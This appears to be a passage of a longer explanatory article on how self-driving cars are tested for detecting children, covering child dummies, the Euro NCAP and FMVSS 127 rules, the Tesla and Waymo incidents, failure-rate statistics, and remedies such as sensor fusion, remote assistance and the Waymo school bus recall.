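Messring's *Playing Child Target (PCT)* (2021) describes a smaller dummy, a two-year-old sitting on a toy car, which is about as close as a standard product comes to a crouching child. In August 2025 the standards body ISO (2025) published a specification for dummies of two small children, meant for testing automated driving systems as well as driver assistance. The European and American tests described below don't use any of these dummies.

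The dummy also has to reflect radar roughly as a child would. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked for NHTSA whether one child dummy and one adult dummy gave the same reflection each time. They moved two car radars towards each dummy from 40 metres to 4 metres, from four sides, and repeated this in ten sessions. Between sessions they took the dummies apart and put them back together.

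The child dummy's reflection varied from session to session on every side. When one of the radars faced its side, as it would if the child were crossing the road, between 57% and 100% of the readings fell within the example limits in the international standard. Readings from metal reflectors of known strength hardly changed, so Rossman and colleagues attribute the variation to the dummy and not to the instruments. (The limits are only a rough guide, since they come from a sample chart for an unnamed radar.)

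If a car stops for the dummy on Monday and hits it on Thursday, the dummy may have changed rather than the software. Testers comparing two versions of the software should run both on the same day without reassembling the dummy in between, then reassemble it and run both again.

### One run on a Euro NCAP track

Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars for European buyers. It tests the emergency braking of cars with human drivers, but a robotaxi tester could use the same setup. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has one scenario with a child, who runs out from behind parked cars.

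The laboratory parks a dark small family car next to the dummy's path and a dark small SUV behind that, both taller than the dummy. The car under test then approaches at a steady speed between 10 and 60 km/h. The laboratory times the dummy so that the car, if it didn't brake, would hit it at a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across the car's front. The protocol lists all 18 combinations of six speeds and three impact points twice, once for daylight and once for night with dipped headlights.

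Until the car reacts, its speed may exceed the target by no more than 1 km/h, and its path may be off by no more than 5 centimetres. Instruments record the position and speed of both car and dummy 100 times a second. The run ends when the car stops, hits the dummy, or the dummy has left the car's path.

The track must be dry, with no rain, no strong shadows in daylight and at least a kilometre of visibility. The background must be plain and free of silhouettes shaped like the dummy, which rules out a garden gnome beside the track. These conditions make results from different laboratories comparable, but they remove most of what makes it difficult to tell a child from a gnome.

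### What counts as a pass

Euro NCAP awards points by impact speed. In its worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h. The car earns full marks if it stops in time, three quarters if it hits at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, and a quarter at up to 30 km/h. The same colour chart covers crossing pedestrians, so a car can score fairly well in the child scenario and still hit the dummy in many of the combinations.

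The manufacturer predicts the result of every combination, and the laboratory checks only a random five by day and five by night. If a check fails, the manufacturer can usually pay for two more runs, and the check counts as a pass if both succeed.

This is a lenient rule for a car that fails at random. Suppose a car falls short of its prediction in 20% of runs. Its chance of passing one check is

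$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 92.8\%$$

and its chance of passing all three checks in the main daylight range is about 80%. The rule is more reasonable if most failures come from the equipment, such as a badly timed dummy.

Unusual clothing has almost no effect on the score. The protocol lists ten variations, called robustness layers, for the child scenario. One is "appearance", meaning a pedestrian with a different colour, shape or accessories. Together the ten are worth 0.25 points out of the 60 for frontal collisions, or 0.025 each. The laboratory can check some of the others on the track, for example by making the dummy run 3 km/h faster or cross at an angle, but for appearance the manufacturer submits data from real driving. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out arrangements of street clutter, but the protocol doesn't apply clutter to the child scenario.

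The protocol also has a safeguard against cars that brake unnecessarily. A manufacturer whose car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test must submit evidence that false alarms are rare in normal driving. Euro NCAP may also add scenarios in which the car should not brake, and a garden gnome beside the road would be a suitable one.

### The American rule and its delay

The US equivalent is a legal requirement for new cars instead of a rating. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, usually called FMVSS 127, uses a child dummy in one scenario.

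| | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| What the child does | Runs out from behind two parked cars | Crosses from behind two parked cars |
| Child's speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Car's speed | 10 to 60 km/h | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Light | Day and night | Day only |
| Result | Points by impact speed | Any contact is a failure |
| Motionless child | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tests for false alarms | Possible, at Euro NCAP's request | Steel plate on the road, and a gap between two parked cars |

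The American test leaves little room to stop. The parked cars are at least 2.2 metres to the side of the test car's centre line, and the dummy takes about 1.6 seconds to cover that distance. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. It needs just under 21 metres to stop under the quicker braking assumptions used earlier, and almost 29 under the slower ones. A car that passes at the test's top speed has therefore detected the dummy and braked with hardly any delay.

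FMVSS 127 includes tests with a motionless pedestrian, but always an adult in the car's path. Its night tests use only the adult dummy. The false-alarm tests require only that the car not brake hard for a steel plate or two parked cars, so a car that braked for every statue beside the road could still pass them all.

The rule is not yet in force. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) covers its history up to April 2026. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024, gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. That November the agency made slight revisions, including correcting an error in the obstructed-pedestrian scenario, the only one with a child (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The main industry association sued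 in January 2025, and the court soon paused the case at the government's request.

In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the automatic emergency braking deadline by two years (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes NHTSA's administrator as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Safety campaigners disagree. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The 2029 deadline stands until the proposal becomes final.

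Few test results for child dummies are public, and the clearest are old. In 2019 the American Automobile Association drove four cars at 20 mph towards a child dummy that emerged from between two parked cars, and they hit it in 89% of the runs. Emergency braking has improved since then, though by less than NHTSA had hoped. Robotaxi companies publish almost nothing comparable, and the Cruise test at 28 mph became public only through a leak.

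### A dummy is also a lifeless figure

A child dummy, like a garden gnome, is a lifeless object in the shape of a person. Software that could reliably tell living children from lifeless figures would label the dummy a figure, which makes both passes and failures in dummy tests harder to interpret.

A car may pass a test because its software has learned to recognise the dummy. Manufacturers can buy the same dummies that laboratories use, and they record many of them during their own test drives. This learning can be very specific. The student-built car was trained on an adult-sized dummy and detected a child-sized one late. A car may also pass without recognising the dummy at all, because its label-free obstacle detection found something solid in its lane.

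When a car hits the dummy, its manufacturer can argue that the software was right not to classify it as a person. This is a poor excuse if the dummy was in the car's own lane, because the car should stop for a solid object of that size whether or not it is a person. The argument is much stronger when the car passes a dummy at the kerb at full speed, because the tester can't tell from its speed alone whether the software would also have missed a real child or correctly recognised a doll.

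A tester can check whether a dummy is a fair substitute for a child by comparing the software's output for the dummy with its output for recordings of real children at the same distance, in similar light and in the same pose. If the software labels 95% of the real children "pedestrian" at 30 metres and labels the dummy "pedestrian" equally often, the dummy is a fair substitute for testing that software. If the dummy gets the label much more often, the track results overstate how well the software recognises children, and if it gets the label much less often, they understate it. The tester has to repeat the comparison for each new version, since retraining can change how the software labels the dummy or real children.

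Tests are also more informative when the dummy's pose varies and it wears clothes the developer has not seen. If a car stops for the dummy in its factory outfit but not in a furry suit, it has probably learned to recognize the outfit rather than a person.

### The dispute over Tesla and child mannequins

The best-known dispute about dummies concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the company sells as Full Self-Driving. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against the system, released a video of a Tesla on a closed track hitting a child-sized mannequin that stood still in the car's lane. The group reported that the car hit the mannequin in all three runs, at an average of 25 mph.

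Tesla demanded that the Dawn Project take the video down, arguing that the tests misrepresented what its technology could do and ignored tests by independent agencies. Tesla's supporters questioned whether the system had been switched on. The Dawn Project responded with more footage and signed statements from people involved in the test. Some Tesla owners filmed their own cars stopping for mannequins, and a few used their own children, which led NHTSA to warn the public against such experiments.

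Both sides had an interest in the result. Tesla was selling the system, and the Dawn Project's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that supplies software to carmakers.

The owners' videos and the campaigners' video don't refute each other, because a car can stop for one mannequin and hit another if the light, clothes or software version is different. To find out why the car hit the mannequin, an outsider would need its log. A complete log would show whether the system was on, whether the driver was pressing the accelerator, and whether the software had detected anything, but neither side published one.

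The Dawn Project staged another demonstration in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It reported that in all eight runs, a Tesla using the supervised system drove past a stopped school bus with flashing lights and hit a child-sized mannequin crossing in front of the car. The bus was real, and the car should have stopped for it whether or not a child appeared, though critics can again object that the mannequin was fake and that an attentive driver would have intervened. Testers can use the same idea by adding something real that calls for caution, because the manufacturer can't blame the dummy if the car ignores a real hazard or signal.

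### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a car stops for the dummy in every one of $n$ runs. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{or approximately} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

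The rule is only an approximation for small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A car that avoids the child dummy in all ten of its Euro NCAP checks could therefore still hit it about a quarter of the time. A top score is weak evidence of a low failure rate, but this isn't a flaw in the rating, which compares cars and also relies on the manufacturer's predictions.

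Even 300 runs can count as far fewer if they are alike. Suppose a tester uses ten outfits and repeats each one 30 times. If the outfit alone determines whether the car stops, the repeats add no information, so the test amounts to ten trials and the limit is 26% again. A tester with 300 runs should use as many different outfits, poses, backgrounds and times of day as possible, and repeat each combination only enough to find out how much the result varies by chance.

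The limit applies only to encounters like those in the test. If all 300 runs use a dummy of a seven-year-old running out in daylight, the results can't be used to estimate how often the car would fail to slow for a toddler standing at the kerb at dusk. A 1% failure rate is also poor for a whole fleet. If children stepped out in front of its cars 1,000 times a year, the cars would fail to slow about ten times.

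### The collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reports that she came out from behind a tall SUV, that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that she stood up at once and walked to the pavement.

Waymo's estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph comes from a human reference model, a set of equations for how a driver reacts. Nobody can rerun the event with a person at the wheel, so the company puts a simulated driver in the car's place. Waymo has published one such model, which assumes a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the danger. This standard is demanding in one respect, because real drivers sometimes look away.

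If the car and the simulated driver brake equally hard, a rough calculation with the stopping formula shows that the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 seconds in reaction time. This is plausible for a computer against an alert person. The comparison then measures little except reaction time, because it apparently starts the simulated driver at the same 17 mph.

Critics argue that a careful driver who saw a school, children and a line of stopped cars would already have been going slower than that starting speed.

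| | Impact speed when starting at 17 mph | Highest starting speed that avoids the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | Under 6 mph | About 16 mph |
| Waymo's modelled driver | About 14 mph | About 13 or 14 mph |

The last column assumes that the child appears the same distance ahead and the braking is steady. Its values barely change between the quicker and slower braking assumptions. A car moving at 6 mph needs only about half a metre more to stop, so starting 1 mph slower would have been enough. A human driver with slower reactions who had slowed to 13 mph would also have stopped.

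Waymo's claim that its car reacted faster than a person would have is consistent with its critics' claim that a careful person would not have hit the child. To compare the car with actual drivers, an investigator would need to know how fast people drive on that street when school starts. If most of them drive at 25 mph, the robotaxi was more careful than the traffic around it, though perhaps still not careful enough.

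The collision provides little evidence about whether the software recognized the child as a child. If Waymo's account is accurate, the software detected her promptly. But she was moving and in the car's path, so the car could have braked for her even if the software had labeled her as something else or not labeled her at all. The collision also doesn't show how the same car would treat a smaller child standing still between two parked cars.

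Neither federal investigation appears to have reached a published conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA's separate, newer inquiry into the school bus recall covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and follows incidents in Atlanta and Austin, according to The Machine Record. Both of NHTSA's inquiries concern caution around children, and neither suggests that the cars failed to detect a child.

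### The toddler who fell in Noe Valley

In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a street with her father in Noe Valley, a neighbourhood of San Francisco. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports two versions of what followed.

According to the father, a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the junction just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her pushchair and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before he pushed the pushchair in front of it.

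The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. The father also said that the car seemed to have detected him and his daughter and displayed a signal that it was giving way to pedestrians. He understandably did not wait to see whether it would stop. The dispute is about the order of events and whether the car stopped for the child or for the adult with the pushchair.

The distance doesn't show whether the car would have stopped for the girl on its own. A car that has just left a stop sign at 5 mph can stop in about 1.5 metres, and even at 10 mph it needs less than 4. The car could have been about to stop when her father intervened. It could equally have lost track of her when she fell, as Cruise's software lost track of the woman its car dragged, and then reacted to a larger obstacle.

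A log with the time of each detection and brake command would show which happened, and Waymo presumably has one. The most useful entry would be the software's track of the girl in the second after she fell, when an upright toddler became a low shape on the road. If the track continued and the car was already braking before the pushchair moved, the car responded correctly, even though it looked terrifying from the pavement. The father says a passenger in the car also reported the incident to Waymo, but a passenger can't observe what the software detected.

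Maxwell mentions two other events that outsiders can't fully interpret either. In San Francisco in late 2025, a Waymo carrying passengers hit a small unleashed dog, a few weeks after another Waymo killed the shop cat. In Denver in August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped suddenly in the middle of the street, which led to a crash between three human-driven cars. The police cited one of those drivers for following too closely. If the Waymo stopped for nothing, this was a harmful false alarm, but the report gives no reason for the stop.

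### Injury rates and rare blind spots

Researchers compare injuries per mile because single events show what can happen but not how often. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than they would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

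This is strong evidence that the cars are safer for pedestrians on average. An effect that large is unlikely to come only from errors in the benchmark, such as unreported human crashes or differences between the streets where robotaxis and people drive. The authors' employer benefits from the result, but others can check the count because it comes from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The study ends well before the Santa Monica collision, and Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, mostly with newer software.

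The average injury rate is a poor measure of the risk to a rare group of pedestrians. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 100 pedestrians and robotaxis injure 8 over the same distance.

| Pedestrians | Injured by human drivers | Injured by robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small children in unusual clothes or poses | 1 | 3 | +200% |
| Everyone else | 99 | 5 | −95% |
| All | 100 | 8 | −92% |

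The robotaxis are three times as dangerous to the children in the first row, but the total still falls by 92%. On these numbers, a city would be right to prefer the robotaxis, and its regulator would be right to demand that the company fix the problem.

Crash records take a long time to reveal such a problem. Suppose human drivers injure one child from the first row every 100 million miles, and robotaxis injure three. Over 56.7 million miles, robotaxis would injure 1.7 such children on average, with an 18% chance of injuring none. Even if they injured none, the rule of three would only show that their injury rate was probably below about one per 19 million miles, a limit more than five times the assumed human rate.

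Robotaxis that run the same software can also make the same mistakes. A tired human driver may overlook a crouching child, but the next driver probably won't. If a fleet's software mistakes a particular costume for a traffic cone, every car with that software may do so, and many of them could encounter that costume on Halloween night. If the costume is new, the fleet's past mileage is of little use in predicting the error.

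Injury counts also depend on how often children step into the road. A car that mistakes toddlers for ornaments and passes them at full speed adds nothing to the injury statistics as long as they stay on the pavement. A tester can look for these cases directly by asking the company how fast its cars pass small children at the kerb and comparing that with how fast they pass adults in the same places. The cars record such encounters every day, so the tester doesn't have to wait for an injury.

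## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

Suppose a company's records show that its cars pass toddlers at the kerb faster than they pass adults. The company could train the software on more examples of toddlers, add a sensor, have a second program check the labels, let the car request help from a person, or make it drive more slowly. The best choice depends on where the failure occurs.

| Remedy | Can help when | Does little when |
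|---|---|---|
| More training data | The software misses or mislabels a kind of object it has rarely met | A filter deletes the detection |
| More kinds of sensor | One sensor has a poor view, or a flat picture passes for a person | The child is hidden, or the object is as solid as a child |
| A second program that checks labels | The detector is confident and wrong | The check makes the same mistake or takes too long |
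| A remote human | The car has stopped and knows it is unsure | A child is about to step out |
| Lower speed | The car reacts late, for whatever reason | The car never brakes, though it then hits less hard |

If the software labels a child correctly and the car keeps its speed anyway, the developer has to change the planning software, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

### More training data and the long tail

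When one car in a fleet mislabels a costume, the company can add the recording to its training data, retrain the software and send the new version to every car. It can also stage rare cases, as Google did with children in Halloween costumes, or create them in a simulator, where producing a thousand examples of a crouching toddler takes little more work than producing one. Waymo reports steady progress of this general kind. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the company wrote that improvements had "materially reduced" how often its cars ask for remote help per mile, but it gave no figures.

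In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that developers will never collect every case, because the world contains a huge number of rare events, each too unlikely to appear in the training data but together too common to ignore. He compares this to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which would probably not include a jackpot even though the jackpot matters most.

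Many of his examples are ordinary things in an unusual combination, such as a student at a street corner with a stop sign printed on a backpack. His own team found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, a common color for children's raincoats. The cause was apparently that its training data included no rain and no construction zones.

Rare events add up across a large fleet. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once per million miles. It would then meet a surprise every 200 miles on average. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so a fleet of that size would meet about 20,000 surprises a week. Most would be harmless, but if one in 10,000 put someone in danger, there would be about two dangerous surprises a week.

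These numbers favour the developers, because the fleet would meet each kind of surprise about 200 times a year and the developers could train on every kind. Koopman's argument is much stronger if the surprises are more varied and each kind is rarer.

| | 5,000 kinds, each once per million miles | 5 million kinds, each once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises for one car | One every 200 miles | One every 200 miles |
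| Times the fleet meets each kind in a year | 208 | 0.2 |
| Share of kinds the fleet meets in a year | Nearly 100% | 19% |

In the right-hand column, a year of driving would remove only about a fifth of the surprises, even if a single example were always enough to fix the software. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. The answer depends partly on generalisation, because a network that learns from ten costumes to recognise a hundred others will encounter far fewer kinds that it can't recognise. The test described earlier measures generalisation directly by training the network on some costumes and testing it on others.

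NHTSA applied similar reasoning to a real fleet in October 2025, when it began investigating a Waymo that had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

Retraining can also fail even when the developer has collected examples of the case. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behaviour is hard to remove from networks trained end to end, but calls this speculation. With synthetic pictures, a network may also learn to detect signs of editing instead of the object, and developers can synthesise only the cases they have thought of.

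More training data is a sensible remedy for a known gap, such as too few examples of crouching children, but it does little to guarantee that the car will recognize a child in a costume that nobody has recorded.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

Lidar may easily pick out a child who is hard to see on camera, and vice versa. Lidar's depth and size measurements distinguish a child from a poster or most gnomes, but they don't help much with a child-sized statue. Radar adds little if the child is standing still.

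A second sensor prevents fewer missed detections if it tends to miss the same children as the first. Suppose the camera misses 5% of children at the car's stopping distance and the lidar misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both sensors miss the same 0.5% of children. But if the lidar misses 40% of the children the camera misses, that share rises to 2%, four times as many.

The camera and lidar detectors will almost certainly miss some of the same objects. A small child half hidden by a bin gives the camera few pixels and the lidar few points. A dark coat at night has little contrast in the camera image and may also reflect laser pulses poorly. The two detectors may have learned from the same drives, labelled by the same people. A later filter can also delete an object that both detectors found.

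The developer also has to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects a child, it misses only the children that both sensors miss, but it also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. If it brakes only when both sensors detect a child, there are fewer false alarms, but in the second example it misses 13% of the children, more than with either sensor alone.

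Tesla, which relies on cameras, argues that people drive by sight and that conflicting sensors can make a car less safe. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them on many more cars and collect more data. Conflicts do cause problems. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. But that is a reason to write a good rule for resolving conflicts, rather than to remove sensors. Driving by sight also has limits, since human drivers hit children in the dark.

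Tesla's record on unexpected braking partly supports each side. Some of the problem coincided with the removal of radar, but reports then fell sharply after the company changed its software. Because that record concerns false alarms, it provides little evidence about missed children. To find out what lidar adds, a tester could run the same recordings through the software with and without the lidar data and count the children whom only one version detects in time. The developer may have to retrain the camera-only version first, because a network trained on both sensors can perform poorly when one is removed.

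### Checking the detector with rules or language

Collecting more examples and adding sensors are both meant to improve the detector. Another approach is to leave the detector unchanged and use a second program to look for labels that don't make sense.

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, written as a set of logical rules about how drivers behave. If several cars ahead change lanes in the same place and no junction explains it, the program infers that something is blocking the road, even if the detector has found nothing. Another rule infers a red light from a stream of cross traffic. The paper reports tests of the rules in the CARLA simulator, using a car with six cameras. The traffic-light rules raised accuracy in all twelve recordings, in one case from 64%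 to 96%.

The obstacle results are less impressive than they look, because every frame contained an obstruction and a program that always answered "obstacle" would have scored 100%. When the obstacle was a stopped vehicle, the version with rules found it in 100% of frames, and the network alone found it in 23% to 93%, depending on the recording.

A harder test used animals that were missing from the training data. To save computing, the rules ran only when the network's estimate of its own uncertainty passed a threshold. The network alone detected no animals, but with the rules the system detected them in 29% of the frames containing animals in one town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. Only 6% or 7% of all frames contained animals, so these percentages may be based on just a handful of frames. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not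 always trigger the rules.

The study did not include pedestrians, and its obstacle rule would rarely protect a child. The program recognises a pattern only after at least two other vehicles have changed lanes, so the rule can't help the first car that reaches a child on a quiet street.

A vision-language model can check the object itself instead. In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) use one network to mark the road surface. Where something leaves a gap in that surface, their program cuts out the patch and gives it to CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. CLIP compares the patch with written descriptions of 19 ordinary categories, such as a car or a person. If CLIP is more than 80% confident in one of them, the program treats the patch as ordinary. Otherwise, it marks the patch as an anomaly.

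On 100 pictures from the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, this raised average precision from 17.2% to 67.4% without retraining. Adding descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75.0%. FPR95, which measures false alarms, fell from 35.7% to 11.2%. However, average precision on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly pictures fell slightly, from 94.1% to 92.8%. PixOOD's average precision on Lost and Found is much higher, at 93.6%, though the test pictures may not be the same.

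This check should help with a gnome in the lane. A child on the kerb leaves no gap in the road surface, so the program never checks her. If she is in the lane and CLIP labels her a traffic sign with high confidence, the program treats her as ordinary. A safer design would use the check only to make the car more cautious, though it would also cause more false alarms.

Neither study's accuracy figures settle whether these checks are fast enough for a car. The time available is the distance to the object, minus the stopping distance, divided by the car's speed:

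$$t_{\text{spare}} = \frac{D - d}{v}$$

The table uses the quicker braking assumptions from earlier.

| Speed | Time to decide, object at 25 m | Time to decide, object at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.8 s | 8.1 s |
| 20 mph | 1.7 s | 3.3 s |
| 30 mph | 0.4 s | 1.5 s |

PixOOD processes 75 images a second, so it would easily meet any of these time limits. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, so it would finish in time only at 10 mph with 40 metres available. Yan and Elger used a desktop graphics card, and their method has to run a large network before CLIP starts, so a tester should ask for its timing on the car's own computer. Running a check only when the detector is unsure saves computing but doesn't make the check faster, and the check never runs when the detector is confidently wrong.

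### Asking a remote human

When a robotaxi can't interpret a scene, it can send pictures to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path. Koopman thinks robotaxis currently need this help except in very restricted conditions. For it to work, he says, the car must request help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the assistant must rarely make a mistake, because the car often can't detect one.

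It is difficult to determine when a car should request help, because its network can be confidently wrong about children who look unusual. The hypothetical network that was 90% confident that a crouching child was a traffic cone would not trigger a request.

The other obstacle is time. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the service isn't designed for avoiding collisions in real time. At 30 mph, a car travels 40 metres in three seconds. Little of the wait comes from the network connection, which has a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds (about 3 metres of travel at 30 mph) from those abroad. A remote assistant can therefore help a car that has stopped in front of a strange figure in its lane, but can't respond in time to help one that is about to pass a child at the kerb.

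A self-driving car that stops and requests remote help can still get the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

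Waymo said in its letter that its cars can reject bad advice, but this car accepted bad advice after it had been right to stop. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises two possible causes: a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence. Neither seems likely, as the stop arms were still out when the car moved off and the assistant was in the United States. A simpler safeguard would be to ask a second person whenever an answer would let the car drive past a possible child or school bus, although the car would then wait longer and hold up the traffic behind it.

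Staffing limits this remedy too. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 5% of the cars needed help at once, perhaps because of a power cut, those 70 people would have to handle 150 requests. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't tell how close the companies are to running short of assistants.

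### Slowing down where children are likely

A lower speed helps even if the software never recognises the child. At 20 mph instead of 30, a car has about four times as long to decide about a figure 25 metres ahead, which gives a slow check more time to finish. A collision at the lower speed would also be less severe.

The car can base its speed on things that are much easier to recognise than a toddler in a costume. In the Santa Monica collision, these included other children, a crossing guard, several double-parked vehicles and a school within two blocks at drop-off time, according to NHTSA (2026). By the earlier rough calculation, driving about 1 mph slower would have avoided that collision.

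Driving 300 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 adds only about 18 seconds. The delay becomes much longer if the car treats every residential street as a school street, and drivers behind may overtake dangerously. A rule that covers only schools and playgrounds will miss children at a birthday party on an ordinary road. The graded braking described earlier deals with some of these cases, because the car slows for a particular figure instead of for a whole street.

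The case for lower speeds rests mainly on stopping distances, which are better understood than detector behavior. The company could still test how well a particular speed rule works by applying it on some streets but not on similar ones, then comparing how often its cars have to brake hard for a child.

Slowing down is not enough where the law requires a car to stop. In the first event that Waymo links to its school bus defect, the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

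### The school bus recall

That defect came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The sensors were working normally, so neither another lidar nor more training images of children would have fixed the defect.

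Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October 2025. The company tested a correction and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. In early December, Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

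The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had used cameras on its buses to document 23 incidents, some of them after the recall. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified also came after the fix. In the recall query it opened in November 2026, NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and look for the cause of the later incidents.

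Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, so the fix clearly did not end the problem, but this doesn't prove that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's earlier investigation continued for almost a year after it. The fleet's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so the number of incidents could have risen while the rate per mile fell. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because the total count is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

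The later incidents may also have had different causes. In January the car drove on after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and correcting the rule about blocking buses would not have prevented that. The car could have passed a test of whether it still classified itself as blocking the bus, and still have driven past the children.

Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. If so, later improvements may well have worked, since that period includes perhaps 20 weeks of school. But an event leads to a citation only if someone reports it and the police act on it, and the first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to one.

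### Fresh cases, new errors and monitoring

Checking a repair by repeating the tests that the car failed can make a useless repair look good. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs a scene. A tester runs 100 scenes, finds 10 failures and sends them to the developer, who changes nothing. When the tester repeats those 10 scenes, the car will pass about 9 of them.

The tester should therefore run the old and new versions on scenes the developer has never had. If the original failures involved a child in a bear suit, the new scenes should include other furry costumes, other poses and other streets. They should also include children in everyday clothes, in case the repair has made the software worse at recognising them. The paired scenes with a child, a gnome and an empty street work well here because they test for both kinds of error.

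Suppose the old version fails in 30 of 300 fresh scenes and the new one in 18. The repair may have fixed 12 scenes and broken none, or fixed 17 and broken 5. In the second case, the 5 new failures need an explanation before release, even though the total has improved. A change to the prediction software introduced the school bus defect, and that change presumably improved something else.

A repair can also make the car brake for more harmless objects. The tester can check for this by running the old and repaired versions on a large sample of ordinary driving and counting how often each brakes needlessly. If the rate rises from 2 to 3 per 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week will brake needlessly 4,000 more times a week. The repair may still be worthwhile if most of these are gentle slowdowns on empty streets, but much less so if many are hard stops with a motorcycle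 behind the car.

Tests before release can't cover everything, so the company has to keep counting failures afterwards. A staged release lets the company compare cars with and without the update on the same streets in the same week. The company should count failures per encounter, such as per stopped school bus or per child at the kerb, so that a growing fleet or a school holiday doesn't distort the result.

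It takes a long time to confirm that an update has fixed a rare failure. Waymo's cars received 12 citations over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. To show with 95% confidence that an update had cut this rate by 90%, the company would need about 18 school weeks without a citation, assuming the cars encountered buses as often as before. When Waymo filed its recall report on 10 December 2025, the last cars to get the update had been running it for only about three weeks, so the company could confirm that the update was installed but not that it worked.

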